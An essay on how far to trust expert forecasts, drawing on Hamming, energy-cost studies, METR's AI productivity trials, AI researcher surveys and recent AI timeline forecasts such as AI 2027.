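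Around 1993, Hamming guessed that by 2020 less than 25 percent of the civilian workforce would be handling things and the rest would be handling information. In 2020, farming, mining, construction and manufacturing employed roughly 15 percent of American workers. Counted by occupation, builders, mechanics, factory workers, drivers and warehouse staff made up a little over 20 percent, though including cooks and cleaners raises the share above 25 percent. Hamming was about right about the share of workers handling things, but less accurate about the rest, since nurses and hairdressers do not mainly handle information.

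The most precise forecast Hamming reports came from an equation that Los Alamos had fitted to the speed of the fastest computer on the market each year. About twenty years ahead, it predicted some 300 million operations per second for 1987, which Hamming says was on target. Although the equation was accurate while the trend continued, it put the ceiling for a single processor too low, at about 3.6 billion operations per second, which modern processors have passed many times over.

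### Energy costs and coding tools

These cases are all hand-picked, as are most of the others people cite. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that believers in long-range forecasting list a few forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list a few that failed badly. Two studies did better by comparing every forecast they collected with what happened, and they found experts wrong in opposite directions.

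*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares past expert forecasts with two simple formulas for six energy technologies whose actual costs were known. The experts had given ranges as well as best guesses. Wright's law assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, so $C = C_0(Q/Q_0)^{-b}$, where *C* is the cost, *Q* the total produced so far and *b* a constant estimated from past data. Moore's law, in the version used, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The researchers started the formulas from various past years and compared the results with costs in 2019.

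The 2019 costs fell within the formulas' ranges more often than within the experts', and the formulas' middle estimates were closer. But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the formulas, expressing more certainty despite having been less accurate for 2019.

Some of the experts' caution may have been social. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80 percent fall in cost over ten years, even though solar power had already done it. That fall is about 15 percent a year, which sounds much less outlandish. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* acknowledges that the study covered only one period and technologies whose costs tend to move together,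 so the six cases amount to fewer than six independent tests.

Experts seem to do better when asked about what they know directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customising it needs. Researchers then use the record of older technologies to turn these ratings into a rate of cost decline. In a test on two kinds of solar power and on onshore wind, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. The researchers ran this test after the costs were known, so the method still needs to be tested on new technologies.

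The opposite error appeared in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the assignment was random, comparing the two sets of tasks gives the effect of AI.

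On average, the programmers expected AI to cut a 100-minute task to 76 minutes. The 54 machine learning experts surveyed predicted 62 minutes and the 34 economists predicted 61, though the researchers paid both groups more for better guesses. In the trial, the task took 119 minutes with AI, with a margin of error from 102 to 139. Even afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time.

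The programmers' predicted times for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they misjudged how AI affected those times. Each programmer did each task only once, either with or without AI, and so never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way.

The slowdown was soon out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial were now an estimated 18 percent faster with AI, and the new recruits 4 percent faster, though both margins of error included no change in speed. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for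 the same reason. The trial therefore left out the people and tasks AI was likely to help most. The models from the first trial are long obsolete, so that trial is now useful mainly as evidence of how poorly people judged the tools they were using.

A listener can't tell from how far ahead an expert is looking whether his forecast is too optimistic or too pessimistic. The energy experts were too pessimistic about the years ahead and the programmers too optimistic about the present, which fits Hamming's saying, but Simon's twenty-year forecast was far too optimistic.

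### What the expert has had a chance to learn

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offer a better test. Kahneman had spent his career on errors of judgement, while Klein studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions quickly. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert must have practised reading them for a long time, with quick and clear feedback. An experienced fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions, but someone who picks shares does not, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

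Kahneman and Klein also concluded that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that he is right, and that skill at one task often doesn't extend to another. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will succeed but not whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, someone who is good at building a technology may have no skill at predicting when it will be ready. Kahneman and Klein's test covers only intuition, so if a forecast was calculated from a trend, a listener can check the calculation instead. They also found that simple formulas tend to predict better than people when the available clues are weak, largely because formulas apply the same rule every time.

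They list long-term political forecasting as a task at which nobody can develop skill, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock asked specialists to estimate the probabilities of political and economic events. According to Collins, the specialists in the book had 12 years' experience on average and barely beat a rule that gave each of three possible outcomes a one-third chance, though they did beat undergraduates. But the book's main forecasts ran for five years at most.

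Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. They used the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Specialists scored 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057 when predicting which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons. There was no real difference when they predicted which borders would change, with specialists scoring 0.097 and the others 0.092.

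The samples were tiny, with 15 nuclear specialists across the two years and nine border specialists. Even so, the nuclear result is evidence against Kahneman and Klein's view that long-range political forecasting is impossible. Perhaps nuclear specialists had an advantage because a weapons programme takes years and leaves signs they know how to interpret.

Tetlock and colleagues also describe a check that needs no knowledge of the subject. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening in each period, its chance of happening within *T* periods is $1-(1-f)^T$. An expert who gives a 10 percent chance within five years, and expects that chance to stay the same in each later five-year period, should give about 41 percent within 25 years. If he says 15 percent instead, he should be able to explain why the event will become less likely after the first five years.

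Suppose a programmer says that AI will finish next week's task in half the usual time. She knows her own code and soon finds out how long each task takes, so she probably knows whether this one is large or small. She gets no such feedback on how much time AI saves, because she never does the same task with and without it, and the tools change every few months. A manager can reasonably use her ranking of tasks by size, but should ask for a measured comparison before relying on her estimate of the time saved.

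Suppose an AI researcher repeats Simon's forecast in December 2026 and says that within twenty years machines will be capable of any work a person can do. He has far better evidence than Simon, whose programs could prove only simple theorems in logic. He may also have become good at predicting next year's models, since he finds out every few months whether he was right. But nobody has had practice at predicting when machines will be able to do all human work, and he may not learn whether he was right about that until 2046. His measurements and trends deserve attention, but his feeling about the year adds little to them. The same goes for a colleague who feels sure that it will not happen in their lifetimes. Someone who discounts both feelings is left with a wide range of possible dates, including some in the near future.

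## Reading a survey of AI experts

A survey of AI experts combines many people's feelings about the future into a single date. In the chapter after "Experts", which is about unreliable data, Hamming discusses questionnaires. He had managers and mathematicians in mind, not AI researchers.

Hamming said that the wording of the questions, their order and the people who ask them all seriously affect the answers. When the American Mathematical Society asked its members whether mathematics had enough money, publications and scholarships, he sent the form back and accused the society of framing the questions to get the answers it wanted. He also distrusted averages over mixed groups, since no real family has the average American family's two and a fraction children. He thought a small, careful sample was better than a large, poor one. Telephone companies, for example, once used a small, well-chosen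 sample to divide the income from shared long-distance calls.

The same chapter contains "Hamming's rule", that 90 percent of the time the next independent measurement will fall outside the previous 90 percent confidence limits. If the limits were accurate, this would happen 10 percent of the time. Hamming admits that he exaggerated to make the rule memorable. His evidence was a table of ten physical constants, such as the speed of light, that physicists had remeasured over 24 years. On average, the new values differed from the old ones by about five times the stated error. He attributed this partly to carelessness and optimism, and partly to experimenters adjusting their equipment until it gives consistent readings and then reporting the consistency as accuracy.

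### Who answered and what they were asked

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times. By October 2025, it had not released the results of its 2024 survey. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, still treat the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. For that survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered each person $50 and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent.

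Because 85 percent did not reply, the results could be skewed if those people differed from the ones who did. Grace and colleagues looked up samples of both groups. Industry researchers were only 61 percent as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, so the survey probably under-represents the companies that build the largest models.

A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raised a different worry, that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks had ignored the invitation. In the survey, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. If worried researchers had been three times as likely to reply, the true share would be about 17 percent. But the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", which makes such a large effect unlikely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that respondents who had barely thought about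 the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median chance of extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5 percent. It also compares the survey with a later one that was 53 percent larger but had a response rate of 4 percent. By Hamming's standard the smaller survey is better, though AI Impacts ran that survey and so is judging its own work.

The main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined answer gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2047. That date had been 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. It moved earlier by one year in six years, and then by 13 years in about 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

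Other respondents, chosen at random, were asked when machines could do every occupation, and their date was 2116. That is 69 years later than the date for every task, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. The order of the questions may have contributed. Before answering, people asked about occupations had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

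The format of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance, and the other half gave the chance for fixed years. The 50 percent point for all tasks was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance.

Hamming's rule helps in interpreting the margin of error. A sample of thousands gives a narrow margin for researchers' average opinion, but that opinion could still be far from the truth. Changing the format alone moved the answer by 17 years. The comparison with physics is loose, because the speed of light is constant, while researchers learned a lot between 2022 and 2023. Still, anyone who had planned around 2060 had to revise the plan almost immediately.

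Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and got 2047 as the year when the average reached 50 percent, so 2047 is not the view of a typical researcher. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that the fitting and the averaging both involve judgement. Suppose half the respondents are sure of 2030 and the other half are sure of 2100. The average curve then stays at 50 percent for the seventy years in between, though no respondent expects any of those dates.

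An older survey shows how much the mix of respondents can matter. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013 and reported an overall median of 2040 for a 50 percent chance of machines that could do most human professions. Three of the groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. The fourth, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, had a median of 2040. Of that group, 65 percent replied, compared with 10 percent of a Greek association of AI researchers, so it made up 72 of the 170 responses. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of the 170 were leading AI experts by citations. The mean was 2081 because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pulled it up. Hamming recommended the median for lopsided answers like these,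 but using it doesn't correct for who replied.

### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet, but some shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and they are typically not experts in the field in question. One question was when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The institute later published the average probability each group had given to this result and to the scores AI had reached on three standard tests.

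| What AI had achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, but both groups expected slower progress than occurred. They made the opposite error about green hydrogen, expecting it to become cheap sooner than it did.

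In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their answers in writing. AI Impacts estimated that its own survey took 16 minutes. In one question, the panel's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. The middle half of the answers ranged from 30 to 81 percent. The highest tenth were 95 percent or more, and the lowest tenth were 10 percent or less.

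On 20 November 2026, 14 years before the deadline, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

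An expert who said 10 percent now has a Brier score of 0.81 on this question, and one who said 95 percent has 0.0025. But these scores cover a single event, and an expert who gave a high chance of a proof by 2040 did not necessarily expect one in 2026. The experts' reasons are more informative than their scores. Many of those with high forecasts cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. An outsider could have weighed that evidence at the time, though OpenAI was the first to solve one.

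The same proof is harder to score against the 2023 survey, which asked when AI would solve such a problem "without more input from humans". Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by a date later than 2047. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so on a strict reading the proof does not count. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis comes closer to meeting the condition, because Anthropic reports that its model found the core algorithm with no human input. Either way, the survey's date now looks decades too late.

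Researchers have also predicted progress too early. In 2016 they gave even odds that by about 2022 a robot would fold laundry as well and as quickly as a shop employee, but respondents in 2023 still thought this was years away. Respondents to the newer surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016.

As Kahneman and Klein would have expected, being right about the next year does not seem to show who is right about the longer term. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that by the end of 2024, AI had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had forecast 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

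### Three views of what the answers are worth

Grace and colleagues write that researchers' forecasts are one important piece of evidence, though not a reliable guide to the truth. AI Impacts argues that every policy already relies on some guess about the future. When nobody has a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guesses. Averages of many noisy guesses can also be quite accurate.

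Averaging removes only the errors that respondents don't share. If each respondent's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of *n* answers has an error variance of $\sigma^2(\rho + (1-\rho)/n)$. With a correlation of 0.25, even the average of infinitely many answers has half the typical error of a single answer. AI researchers read the same papers and see the same products, so their errors are probably correlated. The tournament's forecasters also erred in the same direction, all predicting slower progress in mathematics than occurred.

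Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that a researcher's sense that human-level AI is decades away tells us little, because even the people building a technology can be very wrong about its prospects. He pointed out that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one.

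These errors are famous, so they are subject to the same selection effect as Hamming's stories. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this objection. He claimed only that an expert's feeling is much the same whether a technology is distant or close, not that the technology always arrives soon after an expert calls it distant. But if that is true, an expert's feeling that a technology is close, such as Simon and Newell had in 1957, is no evidence that it is close either.

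In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can get a probability from the record of similar events, from a tested theory or from personal judgement. Insurers have records of car accidents, and astronomers have a theory of asteroid orbits. Forecasters of human extinction caused by AI have neither, so the probabilities they publish are personal judgements that look more precise than they are.

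It is hard to check such judgements against a track record. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. If the true chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected Brier penalty for the error is $(p-q)^2$. Saying 3 percent when the true chance is 0.38 percent adds a penalty of about 0.0007, roughly a fifteenth of the penalty for saying 60 percent when the true chance is 50 percent. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate small risks eightfold and still have an excellent score.

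Wording matters even more for small chances. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier study by the institute in which people's median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5 percent when they answered in percentages. The median was 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. Grace and colleagues note that those respondents were members of the public and that AI researchers may be less easily swayed.

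The institute asked its panel of experts what share of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and then reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the chance of rapid progress. These are different figures, because an expert who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will say so thinks there is no chance that most of it will. The institute corrected its report after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

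Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents can answer that any policy assumes some level of risk, and a government that ignores the numbers and does nothing is assuming the risk is small. Unreliable estimates don't support that assumption either. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, and Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. They therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, except when a precaution is expensive. The decision then depends on whether the chance is closer to 0.38 percent or 3 percent, which no survey can settle.

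Doubt about experts has to apply in both directions. Suppose one researcher is 90 percent sure that human-level AI will not arrive before 2035 and another is 90 percent sure that it will. If a reader thinks people this confident about such questions are right only 70 percent of the time, the first forecast becomes a 30 percent chance of arrival before 2035 and the second becomes a 70 percent chance. A reader who discounts only the first forecast is using Hamming to support a view they already held.

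### When AI developers forecast AI

In Hamming's account, past success makes it hard for insiders to accept a new direction. This fits a mathematician who doubted that AI could prove great theorems, but it fits an engineer at OpenAI less well. Engineers at AI companies have built their careers on rapid progress, so they may be least likely to question the assumption that it will continue. Their employers also raise money on that expectation. If these insiders are biased, it may be towards forecasting dates that are too early.

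AI experts know things that outsiders don't, because they see new models months before the public does, but they disagree with one another. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who were divided on when AI might automate AI research and whether an explosion in capabilities would follow. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

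The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose founder used to work at OpenAI, is a current case. Its best-known work, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has AI taking over AI research in 2027. The group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress was roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario's authors moved their forecasts later, and even the one who expected the fastest progress came to see only a 50 percent chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

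In November 2026 the group reversed course in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Everyone who wrote it now thinks such AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

Hamming's questions are useful here. The group's dates moved later and then earlier in less than two years, so a reader should expect them to move again and widen the range. The evidence comes from one company, so a reader could also ask whether other companies see the same speed-up, and whether faster research on well-defined problems means faster progress on everything else. The group's earlier scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but that is no reason to ignore measurements made since.

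Another strength of the forecast is that readers will soon be able to check it, unlike most forecasts of human-level AI. If 2027 ends without a deliberate slowdown and people are still the best AI researchers, the authors will have been wrong about something they all thought probable. The exception for a slowdown could make the result hard to judge, because companies could delay some of their work without making it clear whether the delay was large enough to count. Readers can ask the authors now how large a delay would qualify.
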